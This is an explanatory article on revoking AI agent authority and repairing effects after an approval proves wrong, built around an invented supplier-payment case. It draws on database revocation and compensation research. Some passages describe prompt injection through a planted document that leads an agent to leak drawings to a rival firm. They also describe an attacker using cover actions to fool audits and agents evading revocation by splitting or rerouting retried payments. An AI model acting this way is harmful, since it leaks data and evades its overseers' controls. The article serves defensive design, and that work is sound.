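# Revoking a chain of AI agent actions after an earlier authorisation proves wrong

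## The problem, with a worked example

In computer security, access control determines which people and programs may read, change or use which resources. Most of it happens before an action is taken. When a program makes a request, a check compares the request with the permissions on record and allows or refuses it.

AI agents fit this pattern badly. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity), describes agents as software that has an identity and permissions and uses a language model to work on outside resources. Somebody gives an agent a goal, and the agent chooses the steps and carries them out through tools and services, sometimes hours or days later. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) contrasts agents with conventional distributed software, where programmers fix in code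 which part calls which. An agent assembles its sequence of calls while it runs, using text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read.

The person who approves the work has to do so before the agent acts, knowing the goal and only a few facts. Sometimes a late step shows that the approval was a mistake. Refusing the agent's next request is easier than dealing with what has already happened. By then the agent has paid people, written to them and passed some of its authority to other agents, and other programs have acted on the results. Database researchers studied both parts of this problem in the 1970s and 1980s. They worked on withdrawing permissions that users had already passed on, and on undoing work that a system had already made permanent.

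### A supplier, a deposit and a bank check

The following case is invented, though agents have done real damage on live systems since at least July 2025. At 09:00 a manager gives a purchasing agent approval A, which lets it take on a new supplier and spend up to 20,000 euros. The manager relies on an extract from a company registry that seems to show that the supplier owns its bank account. The approval is the manager's decision, and it creates a grant, which is a permission in the company's systems that software can check and withdraw.

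1. The agent creates a record for the supplier in the accounts system.
2. It delegates up to 8,000 euros of payment authority to a sub-agent.
3. The sub-agent pays the supplier a deposit of 6,000 euros.
4. The agent emails confidential drawings to the supplier.
5. The sub-agent schedules a further 2,000 euros with the bank for midnight.
6. The sub-agent pays another supplier 900 euros under a separate approval B.
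7. A budgeting agent reads the deposit in the accounts and, with less money left, cancels an unrelated order.
8. At 15:00 a bank check shows that the account belongs to another company.

In step 2, the agent delegates part of its grant to the sub-agent, which then acts under that part. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues distinguish delegation from impersonation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard for trading one credential for another. A program that impersonates a user looks exactly like that user to the service receiving its request. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity and acts openly as the user's representative. The distinction matters at 15:00, because if the log holds only the manager's name, nobody can tell from it which agent paid. South reports that services often log an agent's calls as if the user had made them.

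The deposit, the email, the supplier record and the cancelled order can no longer be stopped. They are effects, meaning lasting changes outside the agents that caused them. An effect commits when it becomes lasting. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) places that boundary at the last point where the system can still withhold the effect. Of the five actions that relied on approval A, only the midnight payment has not yet committed.

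### Stop, find, repair

The company must now stop any pending actions, find everything that depended on approval A, and repair any damage already done.

Stopping comes first because every further act makes the other two jobs larger. But stopping already requires some of the finding, because nobody can stop a midnight payment without knowing that it exists. The trigger in the example is also awkward because it runs from the end of the chain back to its beginning. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a proposed security model for chains of delegating agents, allows for this by letting a downstream security event prompt a review of the parent workflow's operations.

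The company has to find the affected set, which is all the grants, records and effects that depended on the wrong approval. Listing everything the sub-agent did that day would wrongly include the 900 euro payment, which is valid because it rests on approval B. A list of everything done under approval A would miss the cancelled order, because the budgeting agent had its own authority and received only a number from the purchasing agent. To connect the deposit to the cancellation, the company needs provenance, a record of the inputs, grants and earlier steps on which each action relied.

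*ResidualAuth* (2026) illustrates the point about separate approvals with a smaller case. An agent schedules a data export, and the organisation then revokes its grant to the agent's manager. The export must fail if it depended entirely on that grant, but may proceed if an independent grant also supports it. Before the revocation, the two situations can look identical to anyone who checks only who can reach whom through the chain of delegations. The record of who granted what to whom distinguishes them, so a company that keeps only a list of current permissions lacks the information it needs at 15:00.

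The search also has to go further than the first bad item. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that alter their own memory and behaviour, measures the completeness of a recovery over all the discovered descendants that need repair, rather than over the object somebody first reported. Because this measure covers only discovered descendants, a company that never learns of the cancelled order can report a complete recovery and still be short of the goods.

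Even the outcome of a single payment can be uncertain. Suppose the sub-agent had sent the deposit at 14:59 and the bank's reply had been lost. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking the grant would then block a second attempt but would not show whether the first went through. The company would have to ask the bank, and should treat the money as possibly spent until it had an answer.

Repair takes two forms, rollback and compensation. Rollback restores a system to its exact earlier state. Compensation is a new action, such as a refund, that offsets an effect rollback cannot undo. If the 6,000 euros are refunded, the accounts will show two payments where there had been none. The refund also depends on the goodwill of the company holding the money, and that company may never have heard of the deal. Placing the cancelled order again is also compensation, and is possible only if the seller still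 has the goods. Blocking the supplier record is probably wiser than rolling it back, because deleting it would leave the deposit with no payee on file.

Neither remedy works for the drawings, because somebody outside the company has read them or could have. Zhou and Zhang write that a refund may help recovery, but no compensating action reverses an unauthorised disclosure.

Of the three jobs, repair seems to be the one builders of agents have neglected most. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works. That figure combines reverting a fact in the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. The last of these was rarer still. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public artefacts, some of them research papers, and found recovery or rollback clearly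 present in 2 and partly present in 38. It cautions that these counts don't measure how common such controls are, since the systems may have undisclosed ones. The counts do show how little an outsider can reconstruct from the documents. Many mention rollback, but fewer specify which effects it could undo.

### What cancelling the agent's token achieves

The natural first step at 15:00 is to cancel the purchasing agent's access token, which it presents with each request. The IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2022), a draft standard for giving programs limited access to somebody's resources, describes an access token as a credential with attributes such as a scope and a lifetime. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, specify how a program sends the issuing server a request to invalidate a token before it expires.

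Approval A allowed the agent to spend 20,000 euros, and the agent delegated 8,000 of that. Cancelling the agent's token is well worth doing because it stops the agent from spending the remaining 12,000, at least with services that check whether the token is still valid.

The sub-agent, however, has its own token. If it got that token by exchange, cancelling the first token is not guaranteed to cancel the second. Jones and colleagues treat the exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old and new tokens, and they leave the propagation of revocations to each implementation. Lodderstedt and colleagues likewise let the server's policy determine whether revoking one token also revokes related tokens. South calls revocation down a chain of delegations a largely unsolved problem.

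*Agent-ZTA* distinguishes the upper bound of authority that a delegation confers from the portion that an agent can exercise at the moment. At 15:00 the sub-agent's upper bound is still 8,000 euros and its token is still valid, but it should not be able to exercise any of that authority under approval A.

The bank has already accepted the instruction for the midnight payment, and its scheduler will carry it out without checking anybody's token. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes almost the same situation. A controller receives a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes the initiating token and sees the local process exit. But a queue had already accepted a message, and a remote worker can still turn a reservation into a lasting effect. Residual authority is whatever can still act in this way after somebody has withdrawn the grant.

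The company should withdraw the sub-agent's grant under A before it cancels the scheduled payment. The sub-agent has committed its whole allowance, with 6,000 euros paid and 2,000 scheduled. If the company cancels the payment first, the accounts may show 2,000 euros available again while the sub-agent's token still works, and an agent that finds its payment missing may try another route. Zhou and Zhang describe how, after a timeout, an agent may change the arguments, split the request or switch tools, so that the repeat no longer looks like a repeat.

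Shutting down the sub-agent would be simpler, but any work it still has to do under approval B would also stop. Zhu and Wang reject this remedy because deleting a worker revokes too much when two independent grants support it.

| Step | State at 15:00 | Effect of cancelling the agent's token | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supplier record | Committed | None | Block the record |
| 2. Delegated 8,000 euros | Live grant | Uncertain; depends on the server | Withdraw the sub-agent's grant under A |
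| 3. Deposit of 6,000 euros | Committed | None | Seek a refund |
| 4. Drawings | Committed, outside the company | None | Ask the recipient to delete them |
| 5. Payment of 2,000 euros | Pending at the bank | None | Cancel it with the bank before midnight |
| 6. Payment of 900 euros under B | Committed | None | Leave it alone |
| 7. Cancelled order | Committed | None | Order again if possible |

### Four ways an authorisation can be wrong

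People use the phrase "wrong authorisation" for several failures that call for different repairs.

An authorisation may never have been valid, either because the facts behind it were false or because the person who gave it had no power to do so. This can happen even if nothing changes between the approval and the act. Santos-Grueiro notes that an effect can lack authority because it never had a valid justification.

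An approval can also be sound but not cover what the agent did. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a request to change ticket 99 when the only complete justification is for ticket 42. Of 17 security advisories he collected from three agent products, 12 describe an approval that did not cover the executed effect. In one of them, a user approved the command on the screen, and the product ran it with hidden arguments. Several agents can also exceed an approval collectively. Zhou and Zhang imagine an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but the company ends up with two items.

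In other cases the authorisation was valid and somebody later withdrew it. For example, an agent prepares a software release and its only approval lapses, but the release goes out anyway because the service checks only the files, which have not changed. The other five of Santos-Grueiro's advisories are similar. In those, the approval stayed in force after the facts or rules behind it changed, as when a user approved running a script and somebody rewrote it before it ran.

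The remaining possibility, and the hardest to see in a log, is that each step was permitted but the chain as a whole served a purpose that nobody approved. For example, a document from outside might lead the purchasing agent to register a rival firm as a supplier, request a quotation and attach the drawings. The agent is normally permitted to do each of these things. To call the chain unauthorised, the company needs a concrete statement of purpose to compare it with. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) therefore defines intent by the content of a request that a system can enforce, not by the user's unobservable state of mind.

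The purchasing example belongs to the first kind: approval A was never valid, because the account did not belong to the supplier at 09:00 either. The manager had the power to approve. The amounts stayed within the limits and the purpose was one the company wanted. (Sending the drawings counts here as part of taking on the supplier. If it did not, step 4 would fail on scope even with true facts.)

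In the logs, though, the case will look like a later withdrawal, since the grant was live until somebody ended it in the afternoon, but the two need different repairs. If the company had withdrawn a sound approval at 15:00, say because it no longer needed the parts, the deposit would still be a properly authorised payment, and the main repair would be to stop further spending. Because the approval was wrong from the start, every step since 09:00 that relied on it is in question, though not every step need be reversed. The bank check shows who owns the account, but it does not prove that the supplier is a fraud. A real supplier whose invoice carried somebody else's account number could keep the drawings and still be owed a deposit.

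Checking the grant more often before 15:00 would not have helped, because it was live all day. Rereading the registry extract before each payment would have given the same wrong answer. Checking the account's owner with the bank before step 3 would have kept the 6,000 euros in the company.

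## Access control before agents: withdrawn grants and stated purposes, 1976 to 2012

In the mid-1970s, IBM's research laboratory in San Jose was developing System R, an early relational database (one that stores data in tables). The user who created a table, rather than a central administrator, controlled access to it. At first, only that user could read the table or change its rows, but they could grant these rights to others and add a "grant option" that let recipients grant them further. In *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, Griffiths and Wade (1976) worked out what should happen when someone in a chain of grants revokes a right they gave.

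### Revoking a grant as if nobody had made it

Griffiths and Wade treat the grants on a table as a graph. Each user is a point, each grant is an arrow from giver to recipient, and every chain of grants starts at the table's creator. Users may revoke only the grants they made, so the system has to record who granted each right. Without revocation, it would need to store only what each user may do and whether that user may pass it on.

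Suppose users make grants G1 to Gn in order, and someone then revokes Gi. The central rule is that the permission tables must end up exactly as if the users had issued the same commands without Gi. Any later grant that relied on Gi therefore fails, because the user who made it would not have held the right, and so does any grant that relied on that one. A user who also received the right from an independent source keeps it.

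A second grant of the same right may not be independent of the first. Suppose the creator of a table lets user X read it at time 5, X passes the right to Y at time 10, and Y grants it back to X at time 15. If the creator revokes the first grant, X still has the one from Y. But Y got the right from X, so each could keep access indefinitely through the other's grant. X should keep the right only if some other path of grants leads back to the creator.

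To avoid tracing every path, Griffiths and Wade put a timestamp on each grant. When somebody revokes a user's right, the system works through four steps:

1. It deletes the revoked grant.
2. It looks up the earliest time at which the user received the same right, with the grant option, from any remaining source.
3. It revokes every grant of that right that the user made before that time. If no source remains, it revokes all of them.
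4. It repeats the procedure for everyone who lost a grant in step 3.

Suppose X had also passed the right to Z at time 20. After the creator's revocation, X's earliest remaining source is Y's grant at time 15. The first pass therefore removes X's grant to Y, which is older, but keeps the later grant to Z. Y now has no source, so the second pass removes Y's grant to X. X then has no source either, so Z loses the right on the third pass.

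The same steps can take a right away from a user even when the person who granted it still has it. In one of Griffiths and Wade's examples, one user grants X the right to delete rows at time 20. X passes the right to Y at time 25, then receives it again from another user at time 30. At time 35, the first user revokes the original grant. X keeps the right through the second grant, but Y loses it, because without the first grant X would have had nothing to pass on at time 25.

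Two years later, Fagin's *On an Authorization Mechanism* (1978) showed that the original scheme could deny users rights that they should have. System R stored at most one grant of each type, with or without the grant option, between the same two users. If somebody repeated a grant, the system kept the earlier time and ignored the repeat. Suppose that at 09:00 a manager gives the purchasing agent the right to read the accounts, and at 09:10 the agent passes the right to the sub-agent. At 11:00 the finance director independently gives the agent the same right, and at 11:05 the agent repeats its grant to the sub-agent. The system keeps only the 09:10 entry for the sub-agent. When the manager revokes the right at 15:00, the agent's earliest remaining grant dates from 11:00, so the system deletes the 09:10 entry and the sub-agent loses access. The sub-agent should have kept it, because the 11:05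 grant would have been valid even if the manager had never granted anything.

Fagin's version stores every repeated grant, and he proved that it behaves correctly as a result. This small change matters when designing the records of a delegation chain, because a repeated delegation that looks redundant when an agent issues it may, a few hours later, be the only remaining authorisation for work that should continue.

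### Approval A in the graph

The purchasing example makes a small graph. Say the agent delegates at 09:10 and a second approver gives the sub-agent approval B at 10:00.

| Time | Grant | After the manager revokes A at 15:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Manager to purchasing agent, up to 20,000 euros (A) | Deleted |
| 09:10 | Purchasing agent to sub-agent, up to 8,000 euros | Deleted, because the agent has no other source |
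| 10:00 | Second approver to sub-agent, payments to another supplier (B) | Unchanged |

This is the right result, but it depends on the purchasing agent having no other payment authority. Suppose that at 08:00 somebody had given it a general right to pay suppliers. Step 2 would find that grant, and because the 09:10 delegation came later, the sub-agent would keep its authority to pay 8,000 euros to the supplier with the wrong bank account.

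Griffiths and Wade saw this weakness. The first grantor loses control because of somebody else's grant, and cannot predict the outcome without being able to inspect the recipient's other permissions. They therefore let users attach an optional label to a grant. If the manager labels the grant "A" and the agent delegates under the same label, revoking it removes the labelled chain, whatever unlabelled rights the agent has from other people. The label looks like the safer default for chains of agents, because the reason for one particular approval failed at 15:00 and the agent's other permissions have no bearing on that.

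### Eight kinds of revocation

When companies withdraw an employee's permissions, they do not always want to withdraw the permissions that employee granted to others. An employee who moves to another department should lose the old job's permissions, but colleagues who received permissions from that employee still need them for their work. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) therefore added a revocation that does not cascade. It leaves the colleagues' permissions in place and records the person who revokes as their grantor.

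In an example from Bertino and colleagues, with names added here, Ben grants Dora a right at time 40, and she passes it to Eva at 50. Carl grants Dora the same right at 60, and she passes it to Finn at 70. If Ben revokes with cascade, Eva loses the right, but Finn keeps it because Carl had granted it to Dora before she passed it to Finn. If Ben revokes without cascade, Eva keeps it too, and the system now lists Ben as the person who gave it to her, although Dora did. Bertino and colleagues suggest telling Ben about such entries or logging who originally made each grant.

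They also added negative authorisations, which are stored prohibitions that override a user's positive grants. Where many people can grant permissions, the lack of a permission offers little protection, since any of them may grant it later, perhaps by mistake. A prohibition holds until somebody lifts it, and it leaves the blocked grants on file, so a company that blocked the wrong user can restore them all by removing one entry.

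In the model of Bertino and colleagues, however, blocking a user does not block the people who received rights from that user, and the blocked user can no longer revoke those rights. If the company blocked the purchasing agent at 15:00, the sub-agent could go on paying, and the purchasing agent could no longer stop it. The company would have to block the sub-agent separately, or the manager would have to revoke the original grant with cascade.

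*Revocations: A Classification* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) sorts variants of revocation along three dimensions with two choices on each, which gives eight kinds.

| Dimension | One choice | The other choice |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation: how far down the chain | Local: only the direct recipient loses the right | Global: people further down lose it too, unless they have independent support |
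| Dominance: what happens to other people's grants to the same recipient | Weak: they stay | Strong: they go if their givers' own authority depends on the revoker |
| Resilience: how long the withdrawal lasts | Delete: the grant disappears, and somebody may grant it again | Negative: a prohibition overrides old and new grants until somebody lifts it |

Aucher, Barker and colleagues, in *Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes*, later turned these descriptions into short programs that add and remove grants. Their program for a weak local deletion removes the recipient's grant, then checks everyone who received a grant directly from the recipient. To keep the effect local, the revoker becomes the new giver for anyone who would otherwise be left without support. A weak global deletion omits this step. It suits a revoker who has lost trust in the recipient, and so in everyone the recipient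 trusted, but who leaves other givers to judge for themselves.

At 15:00 the company needs a global revocation, because the sub-agent's 8,000 euros come from approval A. The revocation should also be weak. If approval B conferred the same kind of payment right, and the person who gave it got that authority from the manager, a strong global revocation would remove B too, although nothing was wrong with it. The company would also like the withdrawal to last, because another manager might read the same registry extract tomorrow and approve the same supplier.

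In *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, Cramer and Casini call a revocation that is both weak and resilient (lasting) contradictory, because a weak revocation leaves other people's grants alone while a resilient one overrides them. The company wants to ban payments to this account, whoever approves them, and a graph of who may pay cannot record such a ban.

Cramer and Casini also found that the result could depend on timing. Suppose user A has given a right to both B and C. If A carries out a strong global deletion against B just before B passes the right to C, C is unaffected. If B passes it on first, C loses the right, even though A also granted it directly. Strong deletions also allow an untrustworthy user with the power to make them to erase a sound grant without trace, and taking that power away afterwards does not restore the grant.

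The negative variants have a more serious flaw. In *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues showed that under Hagström and colleagues' definitions, a system may admit a user even though every chain from the owner to that user passes through somebody who has prohibited the access. A safe definition exists, but it makes deciding whether a user has access NP-complete. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and the time needed can rise very steeply as the graph grows. The problem becomes manageable if chains have a fixed maximum length or if the graph is a strict hierarchy in the form of a tree. The purchasing example meets both conditions without approval B, but approval B gives the sub-agent a second superior, so the graph is no longer a tree.

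### What the rules leave in place

Griffiths and Wade define their "never granted" rule over the tables that hold permissions, so if a user adds a hundred rows and then loses the right to add rows, those hundred rows remain. The rule also covers one kind of derived object, the view, which is a stored query that other users can read like a table. If a view's author loses all rights to an underlying table, the system deletes the view, but this changes none of the data because a view is only a definition.

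They also exclude the case where an authorised user copies data to a place where unauthorised users can read it, as with the emailed drawings.

Even permissions were not always withdrawn immediately. System R grouped commands into transactions, looked up a user's rights to a table once per transaction, and reused the answer. A revocation during a transaction therefore had no effect until the transaction ended, an early case of residual authority. Griffiths and Wade accepted this delay because users access tables constantly and seldom revoke rights.

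The rule also removes evidence. After the manager revokes approval A, the permission tables look as if the sub-agent had never been allowed to pay the supplier, but the bank statement still shows 6,000 euros going out. Somebody comparing the two would wrongly conclude that the sub-agent had paid without permission. The system therefore has to keep the record of who granted what to whom where revocation does not change it.

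Applying the same rule to effects, so that the company's affairs also end up as if nobody had given approval A, would take more than getting the money back. A database can work out which grants would have failed, because grants depend only on earlier grants, but nobody can find out which supplier the manager would have chosen instead, or whether the budgeting agent would have cancelled the unrelated order anyway. Zhu and Wang, who extend revocation graphs to AI agents, accept the same limit, writing that irreversible effects that committed before the cut-off "remain historical facts".

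### Permissions tied to a task and to continued use

System R records who gave a grant, who received it and when, but not the work it was meant for. In *Task-Based Authorization Controls*, Thomas and Sandhu (1997) considered such models passive, because the permissions stay in a table whatever work is under way. The usual entry records who may do what to which object. Thomas and Sandhu added the step of a task in which the permission is valid, and a limit on its use. A step resembles a signature on a paper form. Its permissions take effect when the work reaches that step, each use counts against the limit, and they lapse when the step is over.

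A purchasing workflow of this kind might have separate steps for registering the supplier, confirming the bank account and paying the deposit. The permission to pay would not exist until somebody had confirmed the account, and it would cover one payment. Much of the money saved, though, would be saved because somebody had thought to include the confirmation step. Task-based control also requires designers to know the steps in advance, whereas an AI agent chooses its steps as it goes.

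Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCON-ABC Usage Control Model*, extended checking beyond the moment access is granted. In their model, a decision can depend on attributes of the user and the object, obligations the user must fulfil, and conditions such as the time of day. The system can recheck all of these during use and end the access when one fails. For instance, a free service may require the user to keep an advertisement open throughout the session. Use can also change the attributes. If a service admits ten users at once and an eleventh arrives, the system may end the session that started first.

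Changing attributes suit payment limits, which the System R model cannot express. A right to read a table stays the same however often it is used, but the sub-agent's 8,000-euro limit falls to 2,000 once it has paid the deposit. Checking during use helps less with payments, since an ordinary transfer finishes almost as soon as it begins. The midnight payment, however, waits at the bank for nine hours after the company discovers the error, so usage control could stop it if the bank took part and checked the permission again before paying. Zhu and Wang likewise caution that such mechanisms work only where the issuer of a permission has a say in every use, and where the controls also cover derived credentials and operations that a service has already accepted.

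### Purpose as a label

Neither of these models records why somebody wants access, but privacy rules often depend on the reason. For example, a customer may let a shop use an address for delivery but not for advertising. *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) arranges purposes in a tree, from general at the top to specific below. Each piece of data has lists of allowed and prohibited purposes, and each request comes with a purpose.

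The system admits a request if its purpose is on the allowed list or lies below an allowed purpose in the tree. Prohibitions take precedence, and each one excludes the prohibited purpose and everything above or below it. Suppose "supplier relations" covers "quotation" and "promotion", and a company allows its drawings to be used for supplier relations but prohibits their use for promotion. The system then admits a request to use the drawings for a quotation but rejects one for supplier relations in general, because that would include promotion.

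All this depends on the system correctly identifying the real purpose. In Byun, Bertino and Li's design, the user states the purpose and the system checks whether the user's role allows that claim. This stops a warehouse clerk from claiming to prepare a quotation, but it doesn't stop a purchasing agent from making the same claim and sending the drawings to a competitor, because the agent's role allows the claim.

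### Purpose as part of a plan

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, infer an action's purpose from behaviour. Their main example is a hospital, where American health-privacy rules let staff use medical records for treatment but not for gossip. They argue that an action is for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible. The action need not succeed, so a doctor who sends a record to a specialist has acted for treatment even if the specialist has nothing useful to add. It is also not enough for an action to happen to help, because the person may have been planning for something else.

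To make this testable they use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of planning under uncertainty. It lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability with which each action leads to each new situation. A reward measures how far an action serves one purpose p and ignores everything else. The value of action *a* in situation *s* is then

$$Q_p(s,a) = r_p(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_p(s')$$

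The first term is the immediate reward. The sum is the average of the best value obtainable from each situation *s′* that may follow, and γ discounts later rewards. An optimal plan always takes an action with the highest value. Tschantz, Datta and Wing also exclude redundant actions, which the planner could have left out without doing any worse. Otherwise, looking at a medical record for no reason would count as being for treatment just because it did no harm.

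For example, suppose an agent wants a quotation, worth 10 points, and can send the drawings before asking for it. The chance of a usable quotation is 90 per cent with the drawings and 50 per cent without them. Ignoring discounting, sending them is worth 9 points on average and not sending them is worth 5, so sending them is part of the best plan. If the part is a standard one that the supplier can quote equally well from its catalogue number, both plans are worth 9 points, so the drawings are redundant and sending them is not for the purpose of getting the quotation.

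An auditor applies the same calculation to a log, using the recorded situations and actions, a model of the available options, and the permitted purpose. An algorithm determines whether any optimal plan without redundant actions would have produced the recorded behaviour. If none would, the behaviour was not only for that purpose, and the auditor has found a violation if the rule allowed no other purpose.

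A match proves much less, because the same action can be part of the best plan for two different purposes. Suppose a planted document leads the agent to register a rival firm as a supplier and send it the drawings. If the 10 points are awarded for getting the designs to the rival, sending the drawings is still the best action. The log entry is the same under either purpose, so the audit cannot show which plan the agent was following.

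Reading more of the log may help. If the agent later asks for a quotation, that step serves the legitimate purpose and is redundant for the leak. This counts only slightly in the agent's favour, since an attacker who expects an audit can have the agent request a quotation as cover, in which case the request is no longer redundant to the attacker's plan.

The result also depends on the auditor's model. An agent that wrongly believed the supplier needed the drawings would have planned sensibly given that belief, but an auditor whose model omitted it would report a violation. Tschantz, Datta and Wing surveyed people about how they use the word "purpose" and found support for defining it in terms of planning, but the survey does not help an auditor determine what a particular agent knew.

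If nobody wrote down the approved purpose at 09:00, the auditor also has to infer it from what the agent did afterwards, so the agent's actions will tend to fit the inferred purpose.

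## Undoing committed work: compensation and selective repair, 1987 to 2025

Revoking a grant changes what the permission tables allow from then on, but it does not reverse payments already made under the grant. Database researchers studied how to undo work as a separate subject, called recovery. Its basic unit is the transaction, a group of reads and writes that a database carries out completely or not at all. If a transfer fails after the money has left one account but before it reaches the other, the database restores the earlier values from a log.

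Undoing a transaction gets harder once other transactions have read its results, because those readers must be undone too, as must the readers of their results. In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) explain that conventional databases avoid such cascades by hiding a transaction's results until it commits and treating the transaction as permanent afterwards.

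### Sagas

Hiding results costs little when a transaction takes milliseconds. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, were concerned with much longer ones, which hold on to parts of the database while shorter and more common transactions wait. They proposed splitting a long task into a saga, a series of smaller transactions T₁ to Tₙ that each commit separately and let other work run in between. Each step has a compensation, C₁ for T₁ and so on, which a programmer writes in advance. The database then guarantees one of two sequences:

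$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n \qquad\text{or}\qquad T_1, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_1$$

Either every step succeeds, or the saga stops after step *j* and the database compensates for what it has done so far.

A purchase might have three steps: reserve 6,000 euros in the budget, order the parts and book a carrier. If no carrier is free, the database cancels the order and then releases the money. This process, called backward recovery, runs from the latest step to the earliest because later steps usually depend on earlier ones. Releasing the money first would temporarily leave the company with an order it had no budget for.

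Forward recovery resumes the saga from a save-point, a stored record of its progress, and retries the failed step. Repeating a step can do harm. For example, a second booking request may bring two lorries unless the carrier recognises the duplicate. A saga can also combine the two methods by going back to a save-point and continuing from there.

A saga exposes its unfinished work to everyone else. Suppose a saga reserves 6,000 euros from a budget of 10,000, leaving 4,000, and another department then spends 900. If the saga fails and its compensation resets the budget to 10,000, the budget no longer reflects the 900 euros spent. The compensation must instead add 6,000 to the current balance, which gives the correct 9,100. Even this doesn't help someone who saw the 4,000 and put off a purchase, because the saga guarantees only its own steps and doesn't identify or notify people who read the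 budget in the meantime.

### A wrong approval is not a failed step

Backward recovery starts when a step fails, and it assumes that everything before the failure belongs to the failed task. In the purchasing example, every step succeeded. The bank check at 15:00 shows that the approval given before step 1 was wrong, and the work that depended on that approval is mixed with work that didn't. If somebody had written the agents' work that day as a saga, backward recovery would do the following.

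| Step, latest first | Compensation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Payment of 900 euros under B | Ask for the money back | Undoes a valid payment |
| 5. Scheduled payment of 2,000 euros | Cancel it with the bank | Correct |
| 4. Emailed drawings | None exists | The recipient keeps them |
| 3. Deposit of 6,000 euros | Ask for a refund | Correct, if the recipient agrees |
| 2. Delegation of 8,000 euros | Withdraw it | Correct |
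| 1. Supplier record | Delete it | Leaves the deposit without a payee on file |

The cancelled order is missing from the table because it belonged to another agent's task, so the saga would not undo that consequence. It would also reverse one payment too many. Splitting the day into two sagas, one for each approval, would prevent only the extra reversal.

The order of repairs also matters, because a refund can take a week and the scheduled payment goes out at midnight. Strict reverse order reaches the scheduled payment early here, but only after the database has dealt with the valid payment made later. If the sub-agent had scheduled the payment before sending the drawings, the saga might have got stuck on an email that nobody can unsend while the bank's deadline approached.

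Agents make sagas harder to prepare. To write recovery code in advance, a developer would have to foresee every path an agent might take, as Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues point out in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026).

### What it takes for compensation to be sound

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz considered a case much closer to approval A. They describe a transaction "committed erroneously". The database had detected nothing wrong with it, but facts discovered later made the decision to commit it a mistake. They call this transaction T and its compensation CT. Any transaction that read data T had written is a dependent of T. The aim is to undo T while leaving its dependents in place and keeping the database consistent.

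Their example is a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may have led the shop to reorder stock and add the customer to a mailing list. The refund depends on the details of the sale, such as the price and payment method. Whether to cancel the reorder or remove the customer from the list is a matter of policy, and a shop might reasonably do neither.

To judge whether a compensation worked, Korth and colleagues compare what happened with a hypothetical run in which T never took place and only the dependents ran. This is close to the rule that Griffiths and Wade applied to permissions, but here it covers data. If *S* is the starting state, *D* stands for what the dependents did and *D′* for what they would have done without T, the compensation is sound when

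$$(T \circ D \circ CT)(S) = D'(S)$$

where the operations in brackets run from left to right. Two conditions together are enough to guarantee this. CT must cancel T exactly when nothing comes between them, and CT must commute with *D*, meaning that the two give the same result in either order. CT can then move forward to stand next to T, the pair cancels out, and only *D* remains.

Compensation works in the budget example because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order. T takes 6,000 from 10,000, a dependent takes 900, and CT adds 6,000 back. The result is 9,100, the same as if only the dependent had run.

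If the dependent is instead a program that cancels an order when it finds less than 5,000 euros in the budget, it finds 4,000 after T and cancels. CT restores the budget to 10,000, but the order stays cancelled, and without T the program would not have cancelled it. The compensation is therefore unsound even though the budget is correct. In the formal model, the state includes what a program has read and stored in its own variables, so reading a balance does not commute with changing it. This dependent behaves much like the budgeting agent in step 7, so refunding the deposit cannot by itself make the company's position sound.

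Korth and colleagues' framework ranges from exact undo to special-purpose compensations, which need only leave the database in an acceptable state. The shop that keeps a customer on its mailing list is doing less than an exact undo. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a later survey of compensation, found many competing formalisms and no accepted standard theory. That seems natural, since what counts as acceptable depends on the business.

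One of their requirements is that a compensating transaction must complete once a system decides to compensate, because aborting it makes no sense. This is awkward for payments, because a database can guarantee completion for changes to its own tables but not for a refund that somebody else has to pay. The entry recording that the company has asked for its money will commit whether or not the money ever comes.

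### Tracing who read what

Leaving dependent transactions in place works for a shop whose stock order was sensible anyway, but less well after an attack. If an intruder inflates an account balance and a legitimate program then pays interest on it, the interest payment is too high even though the program worked correctly.

*Recovery from Malicious Transactions* (2002), by Ammann, Jajodia and Liu, traces the damage in such cases by following reads. Transaction U depends on transaction T if U read a value that T had written. A benign transaction counts as affected if a chain of these dependences leads back to a malicious one. Luenam and Liu's *ODAM* describes a version of this approach built for commercial databases. After an intrusion detector reports the malicious transactions, the tool locates and repairs the damage done by them and by the benign transactions they affected.

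The search works forward through the log:

1. Put the known bad transactions on a list, and mark everything they wrote as damaged.
2. Go to the next transaction in the log. If it read a damaged item, add it to the list and mark everything it wrote as damaged.
3. If an unaffected transaction overwrites a damaged item without having read it, remove the mark, because the new value owes nothing to the old one.
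4. At the end of the log, restore each item that is still marked to its last clean value.

Luenam and Liu's tool does this while the database stays in use. This avoids interrupting users, but new transactions can read damaged items before the tool repairs them, so the list may keep growing during the repair.

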